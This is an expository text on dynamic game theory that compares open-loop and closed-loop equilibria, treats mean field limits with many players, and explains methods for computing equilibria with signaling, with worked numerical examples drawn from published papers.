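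Repeated re-optimisation can also go wrong when each new policy changes the behaviour the policymaker is trying to predict. Kydland and Prescott considered a government that estimates a model of the economy, chooses the best policy for it, and then re-estimates the model because people have reacted to that policy. In most of their examples this process converged, but to the policy of a government that cannot commit. In some it never converged, and attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

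### Inferring what players want

The choice between open-loop and closed-loop strategies also matters to an observer trying to infer the players' goals. Suppose an observer of the three-move game knows U's cost and knows that V's cost is q × x2² + v0², but doesn't know q, which measures how much V cares about x2. The true value of q is 1, and the players follow the feedback equilibrium, so V plays −4 and x2 is 8.

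An observer who assumes open-loop play expects V's effort to equal q × x2 and concludes that q is ½. V seems to care half as much as it really does, because the observer doesn't know that V was counting on U to do part of the remaining work. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the open-loop game with q = ½ has the same path as the true game from every starting point.

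The mistake shows only when the situation changes. If U lost its second move, each player would have only one move, and V would play −9⅓, but the observer would predict −5.6.

Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023) simulated two vehicles in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*. One vehicle, the guide, wants to get the other into a particular lane, and the other wants to stay close to the guide. An open-loop guide would have no reason to steer towards the lane, because it takes the other vehicle's path as fixed. An observer who assumes open-loop play and sees the guide steer there could explain this only by supposing that the guide itself wants to be in that lane.

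Li and colleagues compared a method that assumes feedback play with an earlier one that assumes open-loop play, at ten levels of noise. The observer in their experiment saw noisy positions and headings, but no speeds, and missed nine of the forty time steps. The feedback method inferred costs that predicted the vehicles' paths more accurately, including from starting positions that were not in the data. The result was similar in a test with three vehicles, where the follower also had to avoid the third one.

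All the data came from feedback equilibria, so the experiments measure the harm from assuming open-loop play when players respond to each other. They don't measure the harm from the opposite mistake or show which assumption fits human drivers. Even the right assumption may not be enough to identify the players' costs. Li and colleagues prove that in some games, different sets of costs produce exactly the same feedback paths from every starting point, so even an observer who sees everything without noise can't tell them apart.

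## Does the difference disappear when there are many players?

Open-loop and feedback equilibria differ because rivals react to what a player does. When one player among thousands changes course, the others have little reason to react, so in many games the two equilibria are nearly the same. Whether they are depends on how much a single action still changes the situation and on what the other players can see.

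### More firms, same market

Suppose the sticky-price market has N firms instead of two, and the number of buyers grows with N, so that the clearing price is 12 minus twice the average output. When N = 2, this is the earlier market. The table keeps the other assumptions, including ρ/s = ½.

| Number of firms | Open-loop output per firm | Feedback output per firm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.27 | 3.50 | 0.23 |
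| 10 | 3.83 | 3.92 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0.01 |
| So many that no firm affects the price | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Rivals still react when there are many players. With 100 firms, a firm that makes one more unit loses 0.013 × q from lower later prices if the others follow fixed plans and 0.006 × q if they follow feedback rules, so the reactions remove more than half of the loss. But the loss is now so small that the reactions make little difference to the firm.

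In the groundwater game, by contrast, adding players makes the difference larger. In the feedback equilibrium each player takes 5% of the remaining stock a year, whatever the number of players, so 20 players together take water at a rate of 100% a year and use up half the stock in about eight months. In the symmetric open-loop equilibrium they take 5% a year between them and use up half the stock in about 14 years.

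A firm's extra unit of output changes the price less as the market grows, but a unit of water left in the ground adds a full unit to the stock however many players there are. Each rival would take only 5% of that unit a year, but 19 rivals together would take 95%. Rivals' reactions are negligible only if their sum is small compared with what the player gains or loses directly.

### A continuum of players

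Economists often model a large number of players as a continuum, in which no single player affects the totals. For a large class of such games in discrete time with no randomness, open-loop and closed-loop equilibria are equivalent, meaning that an open-loop plan is an equilibrium exactly when every closed-loop rule that produces the same behaviour is also an equilibrium.

The proof is that no single player can change the totals or the shared state, so each has a single-controller problem in which only their own private state, such as their capital, responds to their actions. Without noise, the best fixed plan for such a problem does as well as the best rule. As in Dubey and Kaneko's example, no single player can trigger a threat that responds only to totals.

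The equivalence doesn't guarantee that the two equilibria are close in a large finite game. In a continuum version of the groundwater game, with a limit on the share of the stock that each player may take, everyone takes the maximum under both kinds of play, because one player's restraint has no effect on the stock. As the number of players grows, the feedback equilibria of the finite game approach this outcome. The open-loop equilibria don't, because each player in a finite game still counts every unit they take now as a unit they can't take later.

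### When everyone can see everyone

In *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, Fudenberg and Levine (2008, first published in 1988) investigated when the small-player intuition is right. They give an example of a two-stage game with a continuum of players in which open-loop and closed-loop equilibria still differ. Players in this game can see every individual's past action, not just the total.

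A small game illustrates this. At the first date, each member of a group decides whether to help with a job, which lowers a helper's payoff by 1 and brings them no benefit. At the second date, everyone chooses between place A and place B. Each person gets 3 if they all meet at A, 1 if they all meet at B, and 0 for going somewhere alone.

In a group of any size, if the members commit to fixed plans, nobody helps, because helping doesn't affect where the others go. If they can see who helped, they can all follow the rule "go to A if everybody helped, and to B otherwise". Someone who doesn't help then saves 1 and loses 2, so everybody helps. The threat of going to B is credible, as in the folk theorem, because once the others are going to B, nobody gains by going to A alone.

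Now suppose the others misread each person's action 1% of the time. With 10 people, the same rule still works, because someone who doesn't help raises the chance of meeting at B by about 0.9 and so loses 1.8 on average. With 68 or more people the rule fails, because the group is likely to misread someone who helped and go to B anyway. A more tolerant rule, such as "go to B if more than ten people seem not to have helped", doesn't restore the incentive to help. With 1,000 people, one person's choice changes the meeting place with a probability of at most about 0.12, so someone who doesn't help loses at most 0.25 on average, less than the 1 they save.

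The group could still give one person an incentive to help, for example by going to B whenever Ann seems not to have. Ann would then help, but nobody else would. A single choice of meeting place can depend strongly on a few people but not on everyone.

*When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies games between one large player and many small ones, where others can observe each small player separately. It shows that as the number of small players grows, the set of equilibria converges to that of a game with a continuum of small players, provided that observations of the small players are noisy and the number of actions the large player controls stays bounded.

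An employer who either pays everyone a bonus or pays nobody is in the same position as the group choosing a meeting place. An employer who sets each bonus separately has more possible actions as the workforce grows. Paying a bonus of 2 to each person who seems to have worked gives every worker an incentive worth 1.96, even with misreadings, regardless of the number of workers.

### Mean field games

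In the mid-2000s Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, developed mean field game theory, a general method for games with many similar players. Each player responds to the distribution of states across the population and ignores their own effect on it.

Solving one takes three steps. The first is to guess how the population's distribution will change over time. The second is to solve the control problem of a single player who takes that distribution as given. The third is to check that the population follows the guessed path if everybody behaves like this player, and to revise the guess if it doesn't. Carmona points out that economists find competitive equilibria in much the same way, by letting everyone optimise at given prices and then checking that the markets clear.

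As in an open-loop equilibrium, each player solves a single-controller problem, and a fixed point links these problems. If a shock hits the whole population at once, as a recession does, the population's path depends on that shock, and the players respond to it as they would under a shock-adapted plan.

The mean field solution also gives an approximate equilibrium of the game with finitely many players, and the approximation improves as their number grows. It is harder to show that the exact equilibria of the finite games approach the mean field solution, and the choice between open-loop and closed-loop play matters for this second result.

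### Banks that lend to each other

The difference can be checked directly in one model, because its open-loop and closed-loop equilibria both have formulas for every number of players. *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk* (Carmona, Fouque and Sun, 2013) describes N banks whose log reserves move with random shocks. Carmona used this lending model to show that an open-loop equilibrium can look like a feedback rule without being a closed-loop equilibrium.

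Let a bank's gap be the average bank's reserves minus its own. Ordinary lending between banks closes the gap at a rate a, and each bank also chooses how fast to borrow from a central bank, or to lend to it. If α is that rate of borrowing, the bank's cost per unit of time is ½α² + ½ε × gap², where ε measures how much it dislikes being away from the average. In both equilibria, the bank borrows at a rate proportional to its gap:

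α = (1 − 1/N) × η × gap

Only the Riccati equation for η depends on the kind of play:

Open-loop: dη/dt = 2aη + (1 − 1/N) × η² − ε

Closed-loop: dη/dt = 2aη + (1 − 1/N²) × η² − ε

With two banks, the factors on η² are ½ and ¾. With 100 banks they are 0.99 and 0.9999, and both approach 1 as N grows.

If a = 0, ε = 1 and the last date is far away, η is constant. The borrowing rate per unit of gap is then √(1 − 1/N) in the open-loop equilibrium and √((N − 1)/(N + 1)) in the closed-loop one.

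| Number of banks | Open-loop borrowing rate | Closed-loop borrowing rate | Extra average cost of closed-loop play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.577 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.36% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.004% |

The banks borrow less under closed-loop play because the others make part of the adjustment, as in the three-move game. If one bank's reserves fall, the average falls too. The other banks are then further above the average and lend more, which brings the average down towards the bank that is short. In a large system, one bank barely moves the average, so the others barely respond.

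The difference between the borrowing rates falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, but the difference in cost falls faster, with 1/N². This is because both rates approach 1, the rate that minimises the banks' total cost, and small departures from an optimum raise the cost only slightly.

In some respects the open-loop and closed-loop equilibria are the same for every N. Borrowing and lending cancel out across the banks, so the average reserve moves only with the shocks. Carmona and colleagues define a systemic event as the average reserve falling to the default level, so its probability is the same under both kinds of play.

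Their full model also includes a parameter q, which a regulator can use to make borrowing cheaper or more expensive. When q is not zero, the open-loop equation should contain the term −(q/N) × η, which the 2013 paper leaves out and Carmona's later survey includes at twice the correct size. The term goes to zero as N grows, so the limit is unaffected.

### Do the two kinds of equilibrium always have the same limits?

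The lending model has exactly one equilibrium of each kind. Lacker proved a much more general result for games that end at a fixed date, where each player's state has its own random noise and players affect each other only through the population's distribution. If the payoffs and the rules of motion are bounded and continuous, and a convexity condition holds, every limit of closed-loop equilibria as the number of players grows is a mean field equilibrium of the same kind that arises from open-loop play. The result covers both feedback strategies and strategies that use the whole past.

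The equilibria in this theorem are "weak", meaning that the population's path may be random even if no shock hits everyone at once. This matters when there are several equilibria, though any sequence of closed-loop equilibria still has a matching sequence of approximate open-loop equilibria with the same limiting behaviour. If there is only one equilibrium, open-loop and closed-loop play both lead to it.

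The proof is difficult because one player can have a large effect under closed-loop play if everyone else's rule responds to that player, as the group's rule responded to Ann. Lacker's key idea is that, on average, few players can be this influential at once.

Conversely, every weak equilibrium is the limit of approximate open-loop equilibria, but Lacker proved this for closed-loop play only when the population's path is not random, and gave some examples beyond that case. Lacker mentions a solvable game in which the open-loop and closed-loop limits differ because the interactions between players are not continuous. The theorem also doesn't cover the groundwater game, because its payoffs are unbounded and its players have no noisy states of their own.

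A player may also care about other players' actions as well as their states. When many traders buy the same share, for example, their average rate of buying pushes up its price. *Large population games with interactions through controls and common noise* (2021) shows that, in games of this type with shocks that affect every player, limits of closed-loop equilibria are again mean field equilibria.

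### Players with unlimited time to watch

Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2019), in *An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games*, found a case in which the limits do differ. As in Lacker's theorem, each player's position is noisy, and strategies may depend on everyone's past positions. But their game never ends, and each player minimises a long-run average cost.

In one example, people wander around a circular town. Moving deliberately takes effort. Everyone benefits when others spend more time near the market, but nobody benefits from being there themselves. In the only mean field equilibrium, people make no effort and are spread evenly around the town. Open-loop equilibria converge to this outcome as the number of players grows.

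If the players remember each other's past positions, they can do better. Everyone goes to the market as often as would be best for the group, and after a long initial period the players begin to check each person's record. If anyone's long-run distribution of positions is too far from the agreed one, all the players switch permanently to behaviour that makes everyone worse off. Because of this threat, each player does best by complying, however large the population. Cardaliaguet and Rainer proved that the average cost in such equilibria can approach any value from the lowest a planner could achieve up to a level at least as high as in the mean field equilibrium.

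An unlimited horizon lets players detect small deviations despite noise. Suppose a player's position changes at a speed they choose, plus noise with variance 1 per unit of time. An observer who watches for a time T can estimate the player's average speed with a standard error of 1/√T. After four units of time the standard error is 0.5, too large to reveal a deviation of 0.1. After 10,000 units it is 0.01, and the deviation is obvious. If the game ends at a fixed date, the noise never averages out completely. In an endless game, the players can wait to react until false alarms are rare, and the costs during the wait don't affect the long-run average.

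These are Nash equilibria, and the theorem doesn't require the players to want to carry out the punishment. For outcomes better than the mean field equilibrium, a mild threat is enough, since the players can go back to wandering, which is itself approximately an equilibrium. Sustaining worse outcomes takes a harsher punishment, which may also require effort from the punishers.

Cardaliaguet and Rainer note that letting players observe each other's actions directly would prevent convergence even in a game that ends, because the noise would no longer hide a deviation. They left open what happens in the endless game if players can use only feedback strategies.

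### Solving the finite game first

The usual three-step method cannot show whether the choice between open-loop and closed-loop play matters, because it begins with one player who faces a fixed population, and for a single player the two kinds of play are practically equivalent.

Liang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Strategies for Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games*, therefore solved the game with N players before letting N grow. Their players are identical, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs that both depend on the population's average state. In the finite game, the two equilibria differ. The feedback form of the open-loop equilibrium comes from a system of four Riccati equations, and the closed-loop equilibrium comes from a system of three.

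As N grows, both systems reduce to the same two equations, with the same conditions for solving them. The limiting strategy depends only on a player's own state and quantities the player can calculate in advance. If everyone else uses it, a player who could see and respond to everybody's state would gain at most an amount proportional to 1/N.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the choice between open-loop and closed-loop strategies is not essential when designing such decentralised strategies, so an engineer can use whichever is easier to calculate. Their conclusion covers large populations of identical players who interact through an average, but doesn't extend to small groups or groups of unequal players.

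### Players who stay important

The difference remains when one player is dominant. Suppose the sticky-price market has one large firm and very many tiny ones, and the clearing price is 12 − Q − S, where Q is the large firm's output and S is the small firms' total output. No small firm affects the price p, so each produces until its marginal cost equals p. Assume their costs imply S = p.

As with two firms, a drop in the price fades faster if the other firms respond to it, here twice as fast as under fixed plans. With ρ/s = ½, the large firm therefore makes 2.77 units at a price of 4.62 in the open-loop equilibrium, and 3.16 units at a price of 4.42 in the feedback equilibrium. Replacing each small firm with ten firms a tenth of its size changes nothing, because the large firm cares only about the small firms' combined reaction.

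In the lending model, the dominant players would be the banks that regulators consider too big to fail, which Carmona suggests adding as major players alongside a crowd of minor ones. Minor banks may have negligible effects on each other, but the crowd as a whole affects the major banks, and each major bank affects every other bank.

The difference can also persist among many players if each of them deals with only a few others. Suppose 1,000 banks form 500 separate pairs, and each bank compares its reserves only with its partner's. Every pair is a two-bank system, with borrowing rates of 0.707 under open-loop play and 0.577 under closed-loop play, and adding more pairs doesn't bring the rates closer. In groups of ten, the rates would be 0.949 and 0.905. Real lending networks lie between such small groups and a system in which every bank deals with every other. Carmona notes that replacing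 the overall average with a weighted network of connections changes the problem dramatically and requires new solution methods.

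## How are equilibria with signaling computed?

Most methods solve a game with signaling backwards from the last date, as with the three-move game, but they replace the state with a belief that all the players share. If the players' strategies cannot affect this belief, the method works almost as it does in a game without private information. If they can, each backward step also has to find strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other. A newer method handles players who share no observations by working with the random shocks behind the observations.

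### Choosing rules instead of actions

Solving a game backwards requires a state that every player knows, so that all of them agree on what remains to be played. Players with private information have no such state, so Nayyar and colleagues give each player an imaginary adviser who knows only the common information. The adviser chooses a rule, such as "play minus half of your reading", because the best action depends on private information that the adviser lacks. The player then applies the rule to what it privately knows.

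The advisers all know the same things, so the game between them has no private information. Its state is the public belief, meaning the outsider's belief about the original state and the players' private information. Gupta and colleagues call the advisers "virtual players" and the rules "prescriptions". They prove that every Nash equilibrium of the advisers' game gives one of the original game, and vice versa. Equilibria are lost only at the next step, which keeps those in which the advisers respond to the common history through the public belief alone.

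Suppose two players want to bring a number x to zero over two dates. At each date player i moves x by u_i and loses u_i², and at the end each player also loses x². The public belief about x starts with mean m and variance 1. Before each move, each player takes a private reading r_i of x, with an error of variance 1. All readings and moves become public one date later. Between the dates, a shock of variance ⅔ hits x. Once public, the two readings from the first date reduce the variance of the public belief to ⅓, and the shock brings it back to 1, whatever the players do.

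At the last date, the advisers face a one-shot game for each value of m. In equilibrium each chooses the rule

u_i = −m/3 − (r_i − m)/5

The player offsets a third of what everybody expects x to be, and a fifth of the surprise in its own reading. Each player's average cost from there on is 2m²/9 + 0.52. At the first date, the advisers therefore face another one-shot game, in which each player pays u_i² now and 2m²/9 + 0.52 later, with m now standing for the next date's public mean. The solution is

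u_i = −2m/13 − (r_i − m)/12

Each stage is a Bayesian game, a one-shot game in which players hold private information, and the function of m links the stages. As in the earlier example with a one-date delay, the calculation does not require working out what a move reveals.

### When the belief depends on the rules

If private information stays private, the public belief depends on the players' strategies, so strategies and beliefs have to be computed together. Ouyang and colleagues show how to do this with an example about a shared radio channel.

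Two senders each have a queue that holds at most one packet, and each sender sees only its own queue. At each of two dates, a sender with a packet decides whether to transmit. If exactly one transmits, the packet gets through and both senders earn 1. If both transmit, the packets collide and stay in their queues. A new packet then arrives at each sender with probability ½. A sender whose queue is still full has to drop the new packet and loses 2, so a full queue means an expected loss of 1. Everybody sees who transmitted.

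The public belief consists of two numbers, π1 and π2, the probabilities that each sender has a packet. A rule is also just a number, the probability of transmitting with a packet in the queue. At the last date, suppose the rival transmits with probability q. Transmitting is then worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, and waiting is worth q − 1, so a sender transmits if q is below ⅔. The equilibrium that Ouyang and colleagues use has four cases:

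| Belief about sender 1 | Belief about sender 2 | Who transmits if they have a packet | Sender 1's value with a packet | Sender 1's value without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below ⅔ | Below ⅔ | Both | 1 − 2π2 | π2 |
| Below ⅔ | ⅔ or more | Sender 2 | π2 − 1 | π2 |
| ⅔ or more | Below ⅔ | Sender 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ⅔ or more | ⅔ or more | Each with probability ⅔/π | −⅓ | ⅔ |

Now take the first date and suppose each sender has a packet with probability ¾. After a collision, everybody knows that both queues are full. After a sender transmits alone, its queue is empty and refills with probability ½. A silent sender is harder to judge, because it may have had no packet or may have chosen to wait. If each sender transmits with overall probability q, the belief that a silent sender has a packet at the next date is

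s = (⅞ − q) / (1 − q)

The belief s depends on how often senders transmit, and how often they want to transmit depends on s, because s determines who gives way at the next date. So the backward step has to find a transmission probability and a value of s that are consistent with each other. Here there are two symmetric solutions.

| | Senders take turns | Senders compete |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of transmitting with a packet | 0.70 | 0.87 |
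| Overall probability that a sender transmits, q | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Belief that a silent sender has a packet, s | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Value of the game to a sender with a packet | −0.11 | −0.45 |

If senders transmit less often, silence is only weak evidence of an empty queue, and s stays above ⅔. A sender who waits while the rival transmits then has the channel to itself at the next date, which makes waiting worthwhile. If senders transmit more often, s falls below ⅔, nobody gives way to a sender who waited, and transmitting at once becomes more attractive. In both cases, the senders' behavior is consistent with the beliefs that motivate it. Ouyang and colleagues point out that choosing a different solution at any step of their algorithm leads to a different equilibrium.

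### Backward and forward passes

The complete method has two passes. The backward pass starts at the last date and finds equilibrium rules for every possible public belief, along with each player's expected payoff from then on. It then moves back one date at a time. At each date and for each belief, it finds rules that are best replies to each other, given the later payoffs and the belief updates that the rules imply. The result is a table of rules for every date and belief.

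In the forward pass, the players look up the table's rules for the starting belief and apply them to their private information. They see each other's actions, update the public belief with Bayes' rule and look up the next rules. In the channel game, if the table holds the turn-taking solution and sender 1 transmits alone, the belief becomes 0.5 for sender 1 and 0.74 for sender 2, and only sender 2 may transmit next.

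The backward pass has to cover beliefs that the players may never reach, because the beliefs that arise depend on rules for earlier dates, which have not been computed yet. It also has to cover them because a sender considering a deviation needs to know what would follow. Tracking beliefs instead of histories still makes the problem much smaller. After ten dates, a sender could have seen up to 2¹⁰ × 4⁹ different histories, or about 268 million, while the public belief is still two numbers. This advantage shrinks with many players, since a grid with 100 values per belief has 10,000 points for two players and ten billion for five.

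*A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2015) uses the same two passes. Its players have private types that change independently given the public actions, as the senders' queues do. The paper proves that the method finds every perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which players use only the public belief and their current type. For games without a last date, it replaces the backward pass with a single equation that the rules and values must satisfy together.

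Neither paper's method finds equilibria whose strategies depend on more of the past, such as those in which players of a repeated prisoners' dilemma punish past defections.

### Where a solution may not exist

A finite game always has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it may not have one in which strategies depend on the past only through the public belief. The usual existence proofs require each player's payoff to change continuously with the strategies, but in the channel game it can jump. If the belief about sender 2 is ½, the value to sender 1 of having a packet jumps from 0 to 1 when the belief about sender 1 reaches ⅔, because sender 2 then gives way.

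This jump carries over to the first date. With both beliefs at ¾, the gain from transmitting rather than waiting falls as the rival transmits more often, reaching −0.52 as q approaches 0.625. At q = 0.625, s drops below ⅔ and the gain jumps to +0.10. The gain equals zero once before the jump and once after it, so there are two solutions. In another game, the gain could jump from positive to negative without ever equaling zero, and the backward pass would then find no probability that leaves the senders indifferent.

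Ouyang and colleagues proved existence only for a narrower class of games, in which actions don't affect the state and each player's private information matters only to the others. In the equilibrium they constructed, nobody's action depends on private information, so there is no signaling. They conjectured in 2015 that an equilibrium based on the public belief exists in their general model too. Vasal and colleagues gave sufficient conditions for a solution in games without a last date, and found equilibria with signaling in an example where players contribute to a public good.

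### Linear rules and Gaussian beliefs

In an LQG game, a Gaussian public belief is described by its mean and variance, or by its mean and covariance matrix if there are several hidden quantities. When strategies cannot affect the public belief, as in the example with delayed sharing, the backward pass requires only one set of coefficients per date. With signaling, the covariance matrix also depends on the strategies, so Vasal and Anastasopoulos solve a matrix equation for every covariance matrix that could arise. The forward pass is a Kalman filter.

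Playing the θ game twice with the same θ shows how this works. At each date, player 1 chooses a, and player 2 sees it with noise of variance s and guesses θ. Both players can see player 2's readings. Let k = 1 and s = 1, the values for which player 1 played 0.57 × θ in the one-date game.

At the second date, player 2 starts with a guess of mean m and variance Σ. Player 1 plays αθ, where

α = 1 − kλ and λ = αΣ / (α²Σ + s)

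The mean doesn't enter these equations, but the variance does. The backward pass therefore has to solve them for each Σ:

| Variance of player 2's belief, Σ | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's coefficient α | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

As player 2 learns more about θ, it reacts less to new readings, and player 1 has less reason to hide.

At the first date, player 1 has to allow for both guesses. If the first guess rises by one unit, the second rises by 1 − λα, which is about 0.76 with the second date's coefficients. Player 1's first coefficient is therefore 1 − 1.76 × λ1 instead of 1 − λ1, where λ1 is player 2's first multiplier. The 0.76 depends on the variance left after the first date, which depends on player 1's first coefficient, so the computation has to solve for all three together. The first coefficient is 0.40, which leaves a variance of 0.86, and the second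 is 0.60. Player 1 hides more at the first date, when revealing information would affect both guesses, than at the second.

Even here, Player 1's cost can jump during the backward pass. With k = 0.2 and s = 0.01, the second date has three solutions if the variance is 1 but only one, at α ≈ 0.76, if the variance is 0.2. The other two solutions disappear as the variance falls. If a solver is following one of them, Player 1's cost jumps when that solution disappears, and the calculation for the first date has to account for the jump.

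### Estimating the shocks behind the readings

The common-information method helps little when players observe nothing in common, because the public belief never changes and an adviser would have to write out a complete strategy in advance. In these games, players also forecast one another's forecasts without end. Babichenko solves LQG games of this kind in continuous time by having each player estimate the random shocks that have hit the system, instead of estimating the others' estimates.

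The earlier example of two firms that read a changing demand is enough to show why this works. Call the starting level of demand w1 and the change between the dates w2. After readings r1 and r2, firm 1's best estimates of the two shocks are

ŵ1 = 0.4 × r1 + 0.2 × r2

ŵ2 = −0.2 × r1 + 0.4 × r2

Firm 2's estimate of demand is 0.2 times its first reading plus 0.6 times its second. The shock w1 is in both of its readings and w2 only in the second, so firm 1 expects firm 2's estimate to be 0.8 × ŵ1 + 0.6 × ŵ2. Every further layer of estimates works the same way.

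| What firm 1 wants to know | Weight on ŵ1 | Weight on ŵ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 1 | 1 |
| Firm 2's estimate of demand | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| What firm 2 thinks firm 1's estimate is | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The weights don't depend on what the firms read, so they can be worked out before the game starts. Firm 1 needs only ŵ1 and ŵ2, however many layers of belief it considers. But each new date adds another shock to estimate, so the list of estimates grows with time. In continuous time it becomes a function, which Babichenko calls the noise state.

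If the players' actions move the state, the way a shock spreads depends on their strategies. A shock changes what the players observe, and their actions in response move the state again. Babichenko describes this with response functions, which are deterministic and give the effect of a shock at one time on the state or on an action at a later time. The calculation starts from a guess at how each player responds to its estimates of past shocks. It then computes how each shock moves the state and how much of it each player has detected, and finds every player's best reply. It repeats these steps with the new replies until they stop changing.

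When a player's rivals use linear rules of this type, the player's unique best reply is also a rule of this type. A fixed point of the calculation is therefore a Nash equilibrium even if players can deviate to nonlinear rules. Whether games of this kind also have equilibria in nonlinear rules remains open.

One version of the paper includes a theorem that an equilibrium exists for a game of any length and is unique for short games, but parts of the proofs are only outlined. The abstract of Babichenko's May 2026 revision states only that any fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, so it is safer to treat general existence as unsettled.

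### The value of shifting a rival's belief

The best reply contains a new term for what a player gains by changing its rivals' beliefs. In Babichenko's main example, two players push a number X in opposite directions. Player 1 wants it near 1 and player 2 wants it near −1, and each sees X only through a private noisy signal. Player 1 pays (X − 1)² + r × D² per unit of time, where D is its push. Player 1's shadow price H follows

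dH/dt = −(X − 1) − V

and its push is −1/r times its best estimate of H. Without V, this is the equation of a single controller. Babichenko calls V the "information wedge". It has the form

V = √p × h(t) + p × ∫ e(z) × h(z) dz

where p is the precision of player 2's signal. The function e(z) is the part of the effect on X of a shock at time z that player 2 has not yet detected, and h(z) is the value to player 1 of raising player 2's estimate of that shock. Each product adds up the three sources of noise: the shocks to X and the errors in the two signals. One version of the paper has only the integral. Another adds the first term, which arises because player 2 at first puts an unexpected reading down to an error in its own signal, and its later actions depend on that error too.

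A game with two moves is easier to check. The number x starts at 0. Player 1 adds u to it, and then a random shock with variance 1 is added. Player 2 observes x with some error and adds v. Player 1 minimizes the expected value of (x − 1)² + u², and player 2 minimizes the expected value of (x + 1)² + v², where x is the final value. Before moving, player 2 forms an estimate of x that lies a fraction K of the way from the value it expected to the value it observed. Its best move is then v = −(estimate + 1)/2.

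If player 1 secretly pushes x one unit further, player 2's estimate rises by only K, and player 2 pushes back by K/2. Player 1 keeps 1 − K/2 of the extra unit, so its best move is

u = (1 − K/2) × (1 − X)

where X is now the average final position. The wedge is (K/2) × (1 − X). The table leaves out the part of the costs that comes from the noise.

| Player 2's readings | Player 1's move | Player 2's average move | Final position X | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
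|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless, K = 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Noisy, K = ½ | 0.82 | −0.91 | −0.09 | 1.86 | 1.65 |
| Exact, K = 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1.80 | 1.28 |

If player 2's readings are useless, the wedge is zero and the players move as in the open-loop equilibrium. If the readings are exact, the wedge is the extra term that separates feedback play from open-loop play. With noisy readings, the wedge lies in between. A player pushes harder when the rival learns slowly, because the rival then undoes less of the push.

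The example also quantifies the failure of separation. Giving player 2 a better gauge changes player 1's move and the average outcome. This effect comes from the signaling term in the section on open-loop play, which is zero if a player's deviation doesn't change the rivals' signals.

### What the two-player experiment found

Babichenko solved the continuous game numerically for one unit of time with r = 0.1 and X starting at 0, on a grid of 40 points. Repeated best replies reduced the error to 10⁻⁵ in 19 rounds, which took about ten milliseconds. The method needs no random simulation because all the response functions are deterministic. Several starting guesses led to the same answer, but this does not prove uniqueness. In longer games, the functions develop sharp features that a coarse grid cannot capture.

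As in the small game, the players push harder on average when signals are imprecise, and their pushes approach those under exact observation as precision grows. The wedge is largest in the middle of the game and is zero at the end, because a rival then has no time left to act on a changed belief.

Babichenko then compared private signals with a pooled signal that gives both players all the information. Pooling lowered each player's cost by about 0.3 to 0.5 when one wanted X at 1 and the other at −1, but by only 0.02 to 0.05 when both wanted X at 0. The players' responses to shocks don't depend on their targets, so better estimates help equally in both cases. The rest of the gain under competition comes from the players' average pushes, because they waste less effort once neither can benefit from the other's slow learning.

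The last experiment made effort four times as costly for player 2 as for player 1 and compared ways to divide a fixed budget of signal precision between them. Total cost was lowest when player 1 received all the precision. Player 2 then hardly pushed at all, and the total effort the players spent working against each other fell by nearly half. The number settled closer to player 1's target, but the saving in effort outweighed this, and Babichenko reports that both players benefited. Giving all the precision to player 2 produced the worst result.

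Babichenko attributes this to player 2's lack of information, which acts as a visible commitment not to fight. The small game suggests that player 1's good information also matters. A well-informed rival who can push easily will undo most of what player 2 does, so player 2 has little reason to push. The finding comes from numerical solutions with one budget, one length of game and one pair of unequal effort costs. In the revised abstract, the claim is only that the best allocation "can starve" the inefficient player of information.

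Babichenko also applies the method to a market in which informed traders buy and sell a share while a market maker sets its price. Earlier models needed special assumptions, such as a single informed trader, to keep the traders' beliefs manageable. With several traders, the wedge measures how much each gains by influencing what the others infer from prices. It disappears if the number of traders grows so large that no single trade affects anyone's signal.

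### Zero-sum games

Signaling is easier to handle in a zero-sum game where only one player has private information. The informed player can choose its rule as if the opponent knew it, because announcing the best rule does not lower its payoff in a zero-sum game that has a value. One can therefore compute the opponent's belief from each candidate rule, without solving for a fixed point.

In the first of Aumann and Maschler's games, where a coin decides which of two tables applies, the last round is worth the smaller of q and 1 − q to the informed player if the public belief in state a is q. Suppose two rounds remain, the belief is ½, and the informed player picks the row that suits the true state with probability α ≥ ½. This earns α/2 in the first round and moves the belief to α or 1 − α, so the last round is worth 1 − α. The total, 1 − α/2, is largest at α = ½, so the informed player does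 best to reveal nothing until the last round, as before.

This calculation gives the informed player's rule but not the opponent's. The opponent can't look up its best reply from the public belief, because it doesn't observe which rule the informed player actually uses. It needs a strategy that does well against every rule the informed player might use. Vasal and colleagues cite work by Li and others that calculates the value of such games with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem with no false optima for a solver to get stuck in.

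When both players have private signals, a common approach is to compute each player's best reply to the other in turn. Guan and colleagues did this for zero-sum LQG games. In their numerical experiments, the value of the game converged after a few rounds, but they have no general proof that it always does.

Whatever the method, checking a proposed equilibrium is easier than finding one, because each player's problem can be solved separately with the other players' strategies held fixed. Take the one-date θ game with k = 1 and s = 1, and suppose a solver stops early at α = 0.5 and λ = 0.4. Player 2's rule is already the best reply to α = 0.5. Player 1's average cost is 0.65, and switching to its best reply, α = 0.6, would lower that cost to 0.64. Neither player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating, even though α is still noticeably below its equilibrium value of 0.57.
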